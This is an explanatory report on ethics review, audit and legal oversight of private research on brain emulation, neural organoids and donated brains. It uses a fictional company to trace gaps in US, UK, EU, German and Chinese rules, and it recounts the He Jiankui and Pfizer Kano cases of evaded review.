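# Oversight and accountability for private research on brain emulation and other human-derived minds

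## What is private research on human-derived minds, and who could it harm?

A human-derived mind is a system, built from human brain tissue, brain scans or recordings of brain activity, that has or might have experiences. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain or shown that a dish of human neurons feels anything, but companies and donor-funded institutes are working on the underlying techniques. They map how brains are wired, preserve the brains of the dead for later scanning, sell computers that run on living human neurons, and keep donated brains chemically active to test drugs on them. This research is private because both its funding and its management come from outside government and universities. That matters legally because many of the rules that protect research subjects are tied to public funding.

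### Four kinds of work, and who does them

Whole brain emulation, or emulation for short, aims to build a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's internal workings closely enough to reproduce what that brain does. It uses recordings of neural activity and a connectome, which is a map of a brain's neurons and their connections. Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, wants to produce the world's largest connectome, the most faithful emulation and eventually "digital human intelligence" (from its home page, *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*). Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross told M2now that the next target is a mouse brain (*Flies In The Machine*), and The Decoder reports a two-year deadline. So far the company has shown a virtual fruit fly, built from published models of the fly's brain and body. Critics do not consider it an upload.

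Non-profits and large companies do this work as well as start-ups. The Allen Institute, a non-profit in Seattle, aims in the long term to build whole-brain models, "eventually even human models". Carboncopies, a much smaller organisation, aims to promote and conduct the research needed to achieve brain emulation. Google Research helped the Janelia campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute map the complete brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly.

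Brain preservation fixes a brain at the end of life so that its structure lasts until someone can scan or repair it. Nectome, the main company in this field, offers to preserve the whole body and brain "for the purpose of future revival", as a founder puts it in *Less Dead*. In *Nectome*, Harms describes visiting the company and buying two preservations at an early price of $20,000 each. MIT Technology Review reported in 2018 that Robert McIntyre, one of the company's two founders, compared the customer's experience to physician-assisted suicide, and that alone makes consent a hard problem here.

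Nectome holds that its method preserves enough detail for long-term memories to survive. The Brain Preservation Foundation, which awarded the company's team a prize for the quality of its preservation, was more cautious in an older statement, saying that nobody had yet validated that preserved brains contain memories. In 2015, the neuroscientist Michael Hendricks called reanimation or simulation an "abjectly false hope", in a passage that Fortune (2018) quoted. He was most critical of the older cryonics firms' frozen tissue, and Nectome's method is newer, but he thought any reanimation or simulation was beyond technology.

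Companies already sell computing with living human neurons. The Australian company Cortical Labs sells the CL1, a box in which human neurons grow across a silicon chip and exchange electrical signals with software for up to six months. According to Neowin's *This is an actual "living" computer, sort of*, each box holds 800,000 neurons, which the company makes by reprogramming skin or blood cells from adult donors. National Geographic's *Scientists want to build 'living' computers* reports that the box costs $35,000 and that customers can also rent access over the internet. The Swiss company FinalSpark uses neural organoids, small three-dimensional cultures of brain tissue grown from stem cells. It put 16 of them online for remote experiments and aims to build "the world's first living processor", largely to save energy. It claims that such processors would need a million times less power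 than digital ones. Its users include universities, so the tissue can be in a private laboratory in one country while the experimenter works in a public one in another. A group at the University of Bristol, for example, used FinalSpark's platform for a system that reads Braille characters with 83 percent accuracy.

The last kind of work uses whole brains. Bexorg, a spin-out from Yale, pumps fluid through donated human brains after death and tests drugs in them while they remain what BioCentury's *Bexorg* (2025) calls "molecularly active". In its latest funding announcement, Bexorg says it restores specific molecular activities but not the brain's higher functions.

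### What an emulation needs

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), the fullest survey of the field, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means that works, whereas an emulation matches them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary may copy the writer's style very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one, because a diary holds far less information than its writer's brain. An emulation would have the memory trace itself, or would report that there was none.

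Building a brain emulation takes three capabilities. The first is recording the activity of neurons in a living animal. Optical methods make active neurons glow under a microscope and can follow very many at once, but usually at 1 to 30 frames a second, which is too slow to detect single impulses in many cells. Electrodes can detect single impulses, but only in hundreds or a few thousand neurons.

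The next step, mapping the wiring, requires a dead brain. Researchers fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each section, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) puts this proofreading at 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron.

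Finally, researchers build a model that represents each neuron as a set of equations with adjustable parameters, such as how fast the neuron recovers after firing or how strong a given connection is. They take the connections from the map and fit the parameters to the recordings. They then check the model against recordings they left out of the fitting, and give it a simulated or robotic body to see whether it behaves like the animal.

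No one has recorded the activity of a whole brain, neuron by neuron, in any species. Zanichelli and colleagues set the threshold for a whole-brain recording at 90 percent of neurons at once, and the later web edition of their survey, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, raises it to 95 percent. The best recordings so far cover about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons of a worm that has only some 300. The figures below combine the survey with Schons's estimates of cost and date. His cost estimates for wiring maps assume that software will soon do nearly all the proofreading.

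| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | about 140,000 | about 70 million | about 86 billion |
| Largest wiring map | whole brain, both sexes | 1 mm³ of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | 1 mm³ of cortex, about 0.00007% of the brain |
| Neurons recorded at once | tens of thousands | about 1 million | very small samples, in clinical settings |
| Price of a wiring map | low hundreds of thousands of dollars (a further one) | low hundreds of millions (the first) | about $100 billion (the first) |
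| First emulation | in 3 to 8 years, about $100 million | 2030s, about $1 billion | late 2040s, tens of billions |

The cost of mapping a brain's wiring has fallen quickly. Mapping the worm cost about $16,500 per neuron in the 1980s, while recent projects in small animals have cost about $100 per neuron. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, expected proofreading by people to cost $7 billion to $21 billion for one mouse brain, on top of the imaging. Schons now thinks the whole job could be done for about $100 million in five years. His figures for humans are much less certain. In the table, a human emulation costs less than the wiring map it would need, which makes sense only if scanning becomes far cheaper than it is today. He allows for ten times the cost and a further 20 to 50 years.

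These forecasts also come from people who want the field to grow. The survey's preface expresses a hope of attracting new talent, and the web edition discloses that one co-author, Philip Shiu, holds equity in Eon Systems. Even so, the forecasts make Eon's two-year deadline for a mouse look very optimistic.

In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of natural speed, for about five minutes of brain time. They had no human connectome, so they extrapolated the connections from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show a single cell. They gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. Despite its scale, this was a simulation by the definition above, not an emulation. Schons estimates that the simplest possible mouse model would run on about 20 graphics processors.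 The main constraint is therefore data, and once somebody has good data for a mouse, a small firm could run the model in one room.

### What the work could do for patients and animals

The medical need for this research is strong. Drugs for the central nervous system fail about 95 percent of the time, and those meant to slow or reverse Parkinson's and Alzheimer's about 99 percent, according to Core Memory. One reason is that developers test them first in rodents, whose brains predict human results poorly. Bexorg addresses this by testing drugs in real human brains earlier in development. The Allen Institute expects a digital emulation of the brain to allow countless virtual experiments on diseases such as Alzheimer's and ALS, and quick screening of new drugs. Research on donated brains could bring benefits soon, but the Institute itself expects the benefits of a human emulation to be decades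 away.

Laboratory animals might also benefit. Cortical Labs markets the CL1 as an ethically superior alternative to animal testing, and Schons expects researchers to run at least some experiments on a model before they turn to a living animal. But good models need data from many animals. Researchers must open the animals' brains to record from them and then slice the brains to map them, so many mice will die before emulation spares any.

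### Could such a system feel anything?

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Many ethicists think sentience is enough for moral status, which means that a being's interests count for their own sake. People disagree about whether a simulated brain could be sentient because they disagree about what experience depends on.

One side holds that the right computation is enough to produce experience, a view philosophers call functionalism. On this view, a pain is any state that is set off by damage, combines with other states, and leads to avoidance and complaint, whatever it is made of. The usual argument imagines a surgeon who replaces a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal just as the old cells did. The person's behaviour never changes, including what she says about how she feels. It seems odd that her experience would vanish at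 the ten-thousandth chip, or fade while she goes on describing it as before, so functionalists conclude that the finished silicon brain feels what the old one felt. Harms explicitly assumes functionalism in his assessment of Nectome, and Wright notes in a Gizmodo article about Eon that transhumanists expect human consciousness to move to silicon one day.

Others think that consciousness requires living tissue. They point out that a simulated rainstorm leaves the computer dry and a perfect model of a stomach digests nothing. Experience may likewise depend on what neurons physically do as living cells, such as keeping themselves alive and bathing one another in chemicals, which a program only describes. If so, the thought experiment with the chips fails because it assumes that only a neuron's signals matter. Functionalists reply that simulating some processes does reproduce them, since a simulated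 calculator really adds. The two sides disagree about whether feeling is more like rain or addition, and no experiment has settled the question. Behaviour cannot settle it either, because a faithful emulation of a human being would insist that it was conscious whichever theory was right.

Which laboratories warrant concern depends on which view is right. If computation is enough for feeling, emulations are the serious candidates, and a culture of neurons matters only if its activity amounts to the right kind of processing. The CL1 holds more than five times as many neurons as a fruit fly, but a fly's brain has an organisation that a culture on a chip lacks. If feeling requires living tissue, no emulation will ever feel anything, and the concern is with the organoids and the donated brains. An overseer who assumes one view is right would therefore neglect research that could cause harm if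 the other is right. Even someone convinced that computation is enough would struggle to classify a given model, because nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

### Who could be harmed

Donors are the first group to consider because they exist today. A donor is the person whose brain, cells, scan or recordings the research starts from. Somebody who gives a little skin or blood may not foresee that her cells will become neurons in a commercial computer. The stakes are higher with a preserved or scanned brain, which might one day yield the most private information a person has. People who pay for preservation also risk money and hope on a revival that may never come, and their families live with the result.

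Families and communities may object to how a brain is used. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Dignitas Cerebri* accepts the dissection of brains for research when the donor gave informed consent, but finds "tremendous concerns" in keeping a disembodied brain functioning after its owner's death. It also describes the main safeguard used by the company Bexorg, which is to anaesthetise the brains to prevent the coordinated electrical activity that consciousness would require.

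The system itself could be harmed if it is sentient. Zanichelli and colleagues want developers to verify emulations by perturbing them in controlled ways and observing their behaviour in a body. These methods are scientifically sound, but some of the tests would hurt a sentient system. An unfinished model might be worse off than an accurate one, because it could have circuits for distress but lack whatever normally calms them. An operator can also copy an emulation or run it faster than a brain, which would multiply the harm from any mistake. Schons expects the first emulations to pool data from many individuals and to lack any one person's memories or character, so one donor's wishes could not settle how to treat them.

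Harm to third parties is the most speculative, because it depends on working human emulations, whereas donors could be harmed with existing technology. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, warns in *Whole brain emulation* that digital people who neither age nor die could bring very rapid economic growth and fix one set of values in place for a long time, in the worst case under a stable totalitarian government. Engineers might also use the same research to build brain-like AI that is less safe than an emulation. 80,000 Hours notes in the technology's favor that emulations might be easier to understand than other AI and might inherit human motives, but it does not conclude that speeding up the technology would be good.

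### When review, audit and accountability act

Suppose a company plans to run a model of a large piece of human cortex. In an ethics review, a committee reads the plan before the run, asks where the data came from and what the donors agreed to, and can refuse permission or attach conditions. In an audit, an outsider checks the laboratory's work against its records and permissions, either during the run or afterward. Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences, such as a regulator or a court, and it usually takes effect after something has gone wrong.

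None of these can replace the others. Bexorg has six ethicists on its advisory board, and according to the National Catholic Bioethics Center they have approved its protocols. This review cannot establish whether staff followed the protocols on a given day, which is an auditor's job, and a company's own advisers have no power to fine it or close it. A court has that power but acts late. It can award money to a donor's family, but if a system suffered during a run, no later judgment can undo that, so most of the system's protection has to come before anyone switches it on.

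## Which existing rules reach a private laboratory?

A private laboratory may need outside approval before it begins work, depending on who funds the work, whether the people involved are alive, and what the laboratory has turned their cells into. Lawmakers wrote most of the relevant rules to address other problems, so a project can go from strictly regulated to unregulated within the same laboratory.

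Larkfield is a fictional company, funded entirely by private investors, with one laboratory in the United States and another in England. A retired engineer dies at 71, having signed a form that leaves his brain "for medical research". Larkfield obtains the brain, slices it, scans the slices and builds a partial emulation, a working model of a few cubic centimetres of his cortex (the brain's folded outer layer). A dead brain has wiring but no activity to record, so Larkfield also grows neural organoids from a living volunteer's skin cells and uses their firing patterns to set the model's parameters. It then sells online access to the model. Nobody can do all this yet, but the early steps are ordinary laboratory work, and the law on them is the same whatever a company hopes to build.

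### Obtaining the brain

In the United States, state law governs the donation of bodies and organs. Nearly every state has adopted a version of the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, a model statute that lets adults leave their bodies or organs for transplantation, therapy, research or education. If the dead person left no instructions, relatives can decide. Hospitals and universities can receive a donation for research, and so can any "other appropriate person", which could include a company. The model act makes it a crime to buy or sell body parts for transplantation or therapy, but not for research. It does not require an ethics committee to review the recipient's plans.

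The main American rule that requires a committee is the Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects. Before such research starts, an institutional review board must find that the risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, that the researchers choose subjects fairly and protect their privacy, and that consent is informed. The National Academies' *The Emerging Field of Human Neural Organoids, Transplants, and Chimeras* (2021), a report from the bodies that advise the US government on science, describes two limits on the rule's reach. First, the rule regulates only research funded by at least one of 18 federal departments and agencies. Second, the research must involve a "human subject", meaning that researchers intervene in or interact with a living individual, or use information or specimens that identify one, so tissue from the dead falls outside the rule.

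The Common Rule does not cover Larkfield's work on the engineer's brain, because he is dead and Larkfield has no federal grant. Even with a grant, the rule would not apply to a dead man's tissue. Suppose Larkfield's staff also interview his widow about how his memory declined, to help them interpret the scan. Because she is alive, a university with a federal grant would need a review board to consider the interviews, but Larkfield would not, because it has no grant. The funding limit also left Facebook's 2012 experiment on its users' emotions outside the rule. Major research universities may apply the rule to all their human research, whatever the source of the money, so a company with a university partner may come under a review board that way, while a company working alone has one only if it chooses to.

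The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and medical devices, has separate rules on consent and review. They resemble the Common Rule, but whether they apply depends on the product, not the funding. A company that studies people to support an application for a drug or device must comply even if it has never received public money. Larkfield would come under these rules if it implanted organoids in patients, or if it gave people a drug that it had first screened on its model. In both cases the rules would protect the patients, not the engineer, and research on his brain alone does not trigger them.

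Some states have gone further than the federal government. Since 2002, Maryland has required anyone who does research on human subjects to follow the federal rules, regardless of who funds the work. A Larkfield laboratory in Baltimore would therefore have to follow the same rules for its interviews with the widow as a federally funded university would. It could still section her husband's brain without a committee's approval, because Maryland adopted the federal rules and presumably their requirement that a human subject be alive. Extending the Common Rule to privately funded research, the obvious reform, would do a good deal to protect volunteers but would not cover research on a dead person's brain.

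British law is stricter at this stage. The Human Tissue Act 2004, which covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, applies to "relevant material", meaning anything that consists of or includes human cells, other than eggs and sperm. Anyone who stores or uses such material for research into disorders or the functioning of the human body needs appropriate consent. The Human Tissue Authority licenses the establishments that remove, store and use it. These rules apply regardless of who funds the research. Larkfield's English laboratory would therefore have to show that the engineer agreed to research, and it would generally need a licence to keep his brain. Scotland has a separate 2006 Act for tissue from the dead.

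Once Larkfield has consent and a licence, it can choose its experiments fairly freely. Jackson (2024), in *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research*, contrasts the strict British rules on embryos with the "comparatively little control" over research on other human tissue once the donor has given informed consent. Researchers must keep records, protect data and plan for findings that affect the donor's health, but these duties all serve the donor. Jackson thinks tissue that could suffer would pose an unprecedented legal problem.

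### Growing organoids from a living volunteer

The volunteer's skin cells start out under the same British law as the brain. Larkfield needs explicit consent from the volunteer herself and must handle the cells under the licensing system. It then reprogrammes them into induced pluripotent stem cells, which can turn into any tissue in the body. The Human Tissue Act then stops applying, because it expressly excludes material created outside the human body, even human cells. No British regulator has authority over the new cell line or the organoids that Larkfield grows from it.

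*Neural organoids*, a May 2026 report from Britain's independent Nuffield Council on Bioethics, attributes the exclusion to the Act's history. Parliament passed the Act after scandals in which institutions had kept organs without proper consent. It wanted to protect the people the tissue came from, and in 2004 it had no reason to imagine that tissue in a dish might one day resemble a brain. Jackson chaired the group that wrote the report, so her article and the Council's findings are not independent readings of the law. But the exclusion itself is written into section 54(7) of the Act.

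The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority regulates embryo research under a 1990 Act, but its remit ends once researchers have taken an embryo apart and made a stem cell line from it. Projects that use embryonic lines then go to the steering committee of the UK Stem Cell Bank, which checks that the consents and approvals are in place. The Bank is not a statutory regulator, and researchers follow its code voluntarily. Stem cells made from skin do not go to this committee. The scrutiny an organoid receives can therefore depend on where its first cells came from, even though two organoids with different origins might be equally capable, or incapable, of feeling something.

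Otherwise, oversight is left to local judgement by university ethics committees, tissue banks and funders. They decide which organoid experiments may go ahead, but the Nuffield Council on Bioethics heard that they do not always feel confident doing so. Companies do a growing share of this work and may have no established review. The Council wants national guidance that suits both companies and universities, and wants both to log every organoid project with their own research governance staff. Larkfield could ignore the guidance, and the Council acknowledges that without legislation nobody could make it send details to a national register. The Council still considers legislation premature because today's organoids lack the complexity that might indicate a capacity for sentience.

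An American laboratory faces even fewer restrictions, especially if it buys its cells. Work on cells from a bank that has removed the donor's identity does not count as human subjects research, even at a federally funded university. Neither does work on tissue left over from surgery if the researchers cannot readily tell whose it was, so nobody has to ask the patient. A federally funded team that collects fresh cells for research must obtain consent and tell donors if the work might make a profit, but it need not tell them that their cells may become brain tissue. The National Academies observe that many people might think donors should be told this, and that review boards differ on what a reasonable donor would want to know. They add that a donor whose name has been removed from her cells may have no privacy left to protect and still be upset to learn what the cells became.

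Many American institutions also have stem cell oversight committees, which could in principle consider whether an organoid might become conscious. The guidelines behind these committees are not binding, and California and New York require a committee only for state-funded research. The Academies found very little information about how the committees work in practice. The committees also concentrate on embryonic cells, and the guidelines exempt reprogrammed adult cells without an identifiable donor, which a commercial laboratory would find most convenient to use. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics describes the American system as dual-track, because private money and permissive state laws allow work that the federal government will not fund.

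*Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research* (Koplin and Savulescu, 2020) found the same pattern in the American and Australian rules. Both countries regulated where tissue comes from and how researchers handle it, but neither limited research because of an organoid's own moral status. Koplin and Savulescu argued that the organoids of the time raised no ethical concerns beyond those of human tissue in general, and that existing stem cell rules would be enough until organoids could plausibly be conscious. The Nuffield Council took a similar position six years later. Koplin and Savulescu still wanted the moral limits settled before consciousness became plausible. Jackson reports that some researchers at a 2019 neuroscience meeting went much further and called for a complete moratorium until laboratories could screen for consciousness.

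### Germany and China

Germany has the strictest law of the four countries on embryonic cells but regulates other human cells much more loosely. Its Embryo Protection Act of 1990 makes it a crime to create embryos for research. Its Stem Cell Act lets researchers import and use only embryonic lines that date from before 1 May 2007, and the Robert Koch Institute, a federal public health body, decides on each project with advice from a central ethics commission. Both Acts are statutes, so they bind privately funded laboratories too, but they do not cover stem cells made from skin cells. If Larkfield moved its organoid work to Munich and kept using the volunteer's cells, neither Act would apply. The Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, considers the current rules adequate for organoids in a dish, but it recommends monitoring the field and wants specialised ethics review when researchers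 transplant organoids into animals' brains.

In April 2025, a subcommittee of China's National Science and Technology Ethics Committee issued ethical guidelines on human organoid research, the first in the world as far as the Nuffield Council knows. The guidelines exist only in Chinese, so the Council worked from an English commentary. They call for specialised ethics committees and for consent that donors can renew if the research changes unexpectedly. For neural organoids, they add limits on mixing human and animal cells and a duty to watch for signs of consciousness by more than one method, such as recording electrical activity and comparing it with other biological markers. No other country in the Council's comparison had guidance devoted to whether the tissue itself might have experiences.

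The guidelines contain no numerical thresholds, as the commentary points out. A Chinese committee that sees organised electrical activity in an organoid must decide for itself whether to stop the work, and another committee may decide otherwise. Setting a number would be hard. In one experiment that Jackson describes, six-month-old organoids produced electrical patterns resembling those of premature infants, but other researchers replied that nobody knows enough about the wiring of infants' brains to make a solid comparison. Koplin and Savulescu suggest treating an organoid as possibly conscious once it resembles a fetal brain at 20 weeks of development. That gives a laboratory something to check, but it would be little help with Larkfield's model, which copies a piece of adult cortex and never goes through fetal development.

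### Scanning the brain

Different laws apply to tissue and to the data produced by scanning it. In England, the slices are still human tissue after imaging, and Larkfield must store or dispose of them under the Human Tissue Act. The image files contain no cells, so they are not "relevant material" under the Act, and Larkfield can copy them or send them abroad without asking the Human Tissue Authority.

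Data protection law generally protects only the living. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to the personal data of dead people, according to the recitals that explain how to read it, but member states may make their own rules. Some have, including France, where people can leave instructions about what happens to their data after they die. British law defines personal data as information about a living individual. Larkfield therefore has a legal duty to protect the volunteer's email address but, unless some national law fills the gap, no such duty to protect the scan of the dead engineer's cortex. The scan could become personal data again if it revealed an inherited disease, since that would be information about his children.

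The volunteer is better placed. The GDPR gives her rights to see, correct and erase data about her and to object to its use, and it gives extra protection to health data. Removing her name may not end these rights, because her organoids share her genome and, as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes, can never be truly anonymous. Erasure is harder in practice once Larkfield has fitted its model to her cells' activity, because deleting the recordings would leave their influence in the model's parameters. Similarly, withdrawing consent to tissue research may achieve nothing once a laboratory has made a cell line.

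The Neuroethics Working Group advises the BRAIN Initiative, a neuroscience programme of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The group spent most of its May 2025 meeting on the ethics of digital brain twins, which are computer models of individual brains, according to the agenda, *BRAIN Neuroethics Working Group (NEWG) Meeting* (NIH BRAIN Initiative, 2025). The speakers included the neuroscientist Viktor Jirsa and the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. The summary of an August meeting, *BRAIN Multi-Council Working Group (MCWG) and Neuroethics Working Group (NEWG) Meeting* (NIH BRAIN Initiative, 2025), describes that discussion as part of the group's work on data sharing. It adds that members were involved in a process to decide whether US states should have uniform laws on neural data.

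By January 2026 the group had turned to brain foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on recordings from many people. One of these, BrainLM, was trained on about 6,700 hours of brain scans. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN Neuroethics Working Group (NEWG) Meeting* (2026) records that members considered how people might remove their data if they withdraw consent after training. The law professor Barbara Evans explained the limits of consent as a safeguard and described a shift towards duties on whoever holds the data, with enforceable standards for access and use. Such duties would suit the engineer's scan particularly well, because he is dead and can't consent again or complain. But the group advises a public funder and has no power over Larkfield. The concerns it listed from its sessions, including the one on brain twins, were data collection, privacy and misuse, but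 not the welfare of the twin.

### Building and running the emulation

Larkfield needs no permission under any of these American or British rules when it first runs the model, because it uses no tissue, studies no living person and has no medical product for the FDA to assess. A lawyer might argue that a sufficiently faithful emulation is a "living individual" and so a human subject. Even if that argument succeeded, the Common Rule would not cover a privately funded run. A model of a few cubic centimetres of cortex would also be a poor test case for the argument.

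Animal law shows that research can be regulated even when it is privately funded and its subjects cannot consent. The US Animal Welfare Act covers research on warm-blooded animals regardless of funding, but excludes birds, rats and mice bred for research. British law protects all living vertebrates, as well as cephalopods such as octopuses. To experiment on even one octopus in England, a company needs licences for the premises, the researcher and the project, and a local ethics body must first review the project. Larkfield needs no such licences or review to run its model of human cortex. The comparison is limited, however, because legislators relied on the observed behaviour of live animals when they accepted that octopuses can suffer, and there is no equivalent evidence about emulations.

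The European Union's AI Act would not fill the gap during development either. The Act covers only AI systems, which it defines as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs. Larkfield's model predicts activity using parameters fitted to data and would probably qualify, although the company could argue that it is solving equations, as a weather forecaster does. The Act also exempts systems that developers build and use "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Larkfield might not qualify for that exemption because it has always planned to sell access. But a second exemption covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. A company can therefore run, alter and damage an emulation inside its own laboratory for years before the Act's ordinary duties begin.

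### Selling access

Once Larkfield offers the model to European customers, the research exemptions end and the AI Act's requirements depend largely on what customers do with it. The Act bans some manipulative techniques and sets requirements for high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education. A firm that used the model to assess job applicants could owe them duties. In the United States, the FDA could regulate the model if Larkfield sold it to diagnose or treat patients. These rules protect people such as applicants and patients, but none of them limits what a customer may do to the emulation.

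British patent law is one of the few sets of rules under which an official might ask whether a laboratory's business is moral. An inventor cannot patent something whose commercial use would offend public policy or morality, and European judges and British authorities have ruled out patents on human embryos on that ground. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics says that organoids made from reprogrammed adult cells can be patentable. If Larkfield were refused a patent on its organoids, it could still use them, but so could its competitors.

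Ethics review might also miss the customers, regardless of funding. Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cognitive Digital Twins* that the ethics of human subjects research does not clearly cover simulations of people, because many organisations that run them are not doing research. Their main example is an imaginary patient, Diego, whose clinic builds a model of how he thinks from his therapy transcripts, sleep data and phone use. Before changing his treatment, staff use the model to test whether a blunt message would motivate or shame him, and whether involving his family would help. If the clinic had tested these approaches on Diego as part of a study, it would have needed his consent and a committee's approval. Because it tests them on a model to plan his care, it may need neither. An employer could likewise simulate whether a worker is about to resign, and classify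 this as management rather than research.

Doctors and employers have always guessed how people will react, and few people would want a committee to approve every guess. Bonagiri and colleagues accept that simulation is harmless in itself, but they object when others treat the model's answer as the person's own. For example, Diego might say that family involvement would hurt him, and the clinic might believe the model's prediction instead. They propose independent review in proportion to the risk, and separate consent to being modelled, since a patient who agrees to the use of his records has not obviously agreed to have his mind simulated. Their cases are hypothetical, and they deliberately leave open whether any such model could be conscious. The argument still matters for Larkfield. If a drug company rents the model to choose advertisements, that is marketing rather than research, so a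 reform that only extended the Common Rule to all privately funded research would not cover it.

The argument fits the engineer less well than it fits Diego, because the engineer is dead and nobody will treat him according to what the model predicts. Bonagiri and colleagues regard a model built from a fixed archive, such as an avatar of a dead person, as a weaker boundary case that matters when people use it as evidence of what a particular person thinks. A partial model of cortex could not be used that way, but a complete emulation could, for instance if the engineer's children disagreed about what he would have wanted done with his house.

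One international instrument covers companies' work on neurotechnology from design to disposal. In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which UNESCO calls the first global standard-setting instrument in the field. It took effect on 12 November (Smedley, 2025). Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* explains that the Recommendation is not legally binding, but that private companies, research organisations and governments should all take it into account. It promotes well-being and freedom of thought, as UN News' *Mind over machine* (2025) reports, and calls for developers and researchers to be accountable for their actions. It also advises governments to set up legal and ethical frameworks to monitor the use of neurotechnology. If Britain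 or an American state did that and included emulation, Larkfield would face binding rules. Until then, it can cite the Recommendation publicly without changing how its laboratory works.

In the table, "no" means the rule itself does not apply to that step, though an earlier duty, such as respecting a donor's conditions, may carry over.

| Rule | Dead donor's brain | Organoids from a living volunteer | Brain scan | Running the model | Selling access |
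|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Common Rule | No | Only with federal money and an identifiable donor | No | No | No |
| US FDA rules | No | Only if the work leads to tests in people | No | No | Only for medical uses |
| US anatomical gift law | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Maryland's statute | No | Yes, if the donor is identifiable | No | No | No |
| UK Human Tissue Act | Yes | Until the cells become a stem cell line | Slices yes, images no | No | No |
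| UK embryo law | No | No; covers embryos until they yield a cell line | No | No | No |
| German Stem Cell Act | No | No; covers embryonic lines only | No | No | No |
| Chinese organoid guidelines | No | Yes, but without numerical thresholds | No | No | No |
| EU GDPR | No | Yes, for the volunteer's data | Not for the dead donor, unless national law adds protection | Only for the volunteer's data | Only for living people's data |
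| EU AI Act | No | No | No | Largely exempt before sale | Yes, with duties that depend on the use |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Not binding | Not binding | Not binding | Not binding | Not binding |

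## What happened when private research escaped ethics review?

Larkfield could legally do most of its work without an ethics committee. The closest evidence of what might follow comes from medicine and psychology. In four well-documented cases, privately funded researchers experimented on people without an independent committee's approval. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui forged an approval. A doctor working with the drug company Pfizer in Nigeria wrote one after the trial and backdated it. An American herpes researcher took his volunteers to a Caribbean island. Facebook had no duty to seek approval.

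### A forged certificate in Shenzhen

In November 2018, He Jiankui, an associate professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology, announced the birth of the world's first gene-edited babies. He had edited human embryos with CRISPR, a technique for changing DNA at a chosen point, to try to make the children immune to HIV. Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) reports that prosecutors told the court his team had recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV, and that two of the women became pregnant and gave birth to three babies in total.

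Provincial investigators found that He Jiankui had used "self-raised funds" and deliberately evaded supervision, according to KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China*. He also forged blood tests, because China bars people with HIV from assisted reproduction. China Daily reported that he obtained a fabricated ethics certificate through other parties. The doctors who implanted the embryos did not know they had been edited, according to the court account in Sixth Tone. Because of the forgeries, hospital staff who might have refused to take part had no reason to.

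The authorities opened an investigation as soon as he made his announcement, and his university dismissed him in January 2019, as Scientific American's *What CRISPR-Baby Prison Sentences Mean for Research* notes. That December a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues from medical institutes received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. All three pleaded guilty. The court heard the case in private to protect the families, so outsiders know the evidence mainly through official summaries.

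The three were charged with illegal medical practice because none of them was a qualified doctor. A company that mistreated an emulation would not be practising medicine, so this law would not apply, even in a country that enforced it strictly.

### A backdated letter in Kano

In 1996 a meningitis epidemic killed more than 15,000 people in Africa. Pfizer was developing an antibiotic called Trovan, which it expected to earn up to $1 billion a year in the United States, and it sent researchers to a field hospital in Kano, Nigeria. Over two weeks they gave Trovan to 100 children and a comparison drug to another 100, according to *Pfizer Experiment Spurs Criminal Probe* (Stephens, 2001). Eleven children died, and others were left deaf or lame. Pfizer has said that the experiment caused none of these deaths or injuries.

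Five of the children who died had received Trovan and six had received the comparison drug, according to Deseret News' *Panel faults Pfizer in 1996 Nigerian drug trial*, which carried a Washington Post investigation, so the deaths alone do not show that Trovan was the worse treatment. The stronger complaint concerns permission. Pfizer justified the trial with a letter from the hospital's ethics committee, dated 28 March 1996, a week before the trial began, and submitted it to the FDA. But the hospital had no ethics committee at that time, and the letterhead did not exist until months after the trial. Abdulhamid Isa Dutse, the Kano doctor who was officially in charge, admitted that he had written the letter afterwards and backdated it. Pfizer then called the letter "incorrect" and said it had believed at the time that its researchers had followed proper procedure.

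The two sides also disagree about consent. Pfizer said that local nurses explained the experiment and that parents agreed verbally. A panel of Nigerian medical experts found no record that anyone had told the families about an experiment. Both could be true, since a conversation leaves no record. This is one reason reviewers ask for signed forms or independent witnesses.

The trial became public in December 2000, when the Washington Post published an investigation of drug testing abroad. Voice of America noted that Nigeria appointed its panel only after that. The panel called the experiment "an illegal trial of an unregistered drug" and found that Pfizer's American staff had controlled it, with Dutse leading in name only. The Nigerian government never released the report. The families' lawyer traced one copy to a government safe, then heard that the copy had been stolen. The findings became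 public in 2006 because an anonymous source gave the Post a copy. Pfizer still maintained that the government had known about the trial and that Trovan had saved lives.

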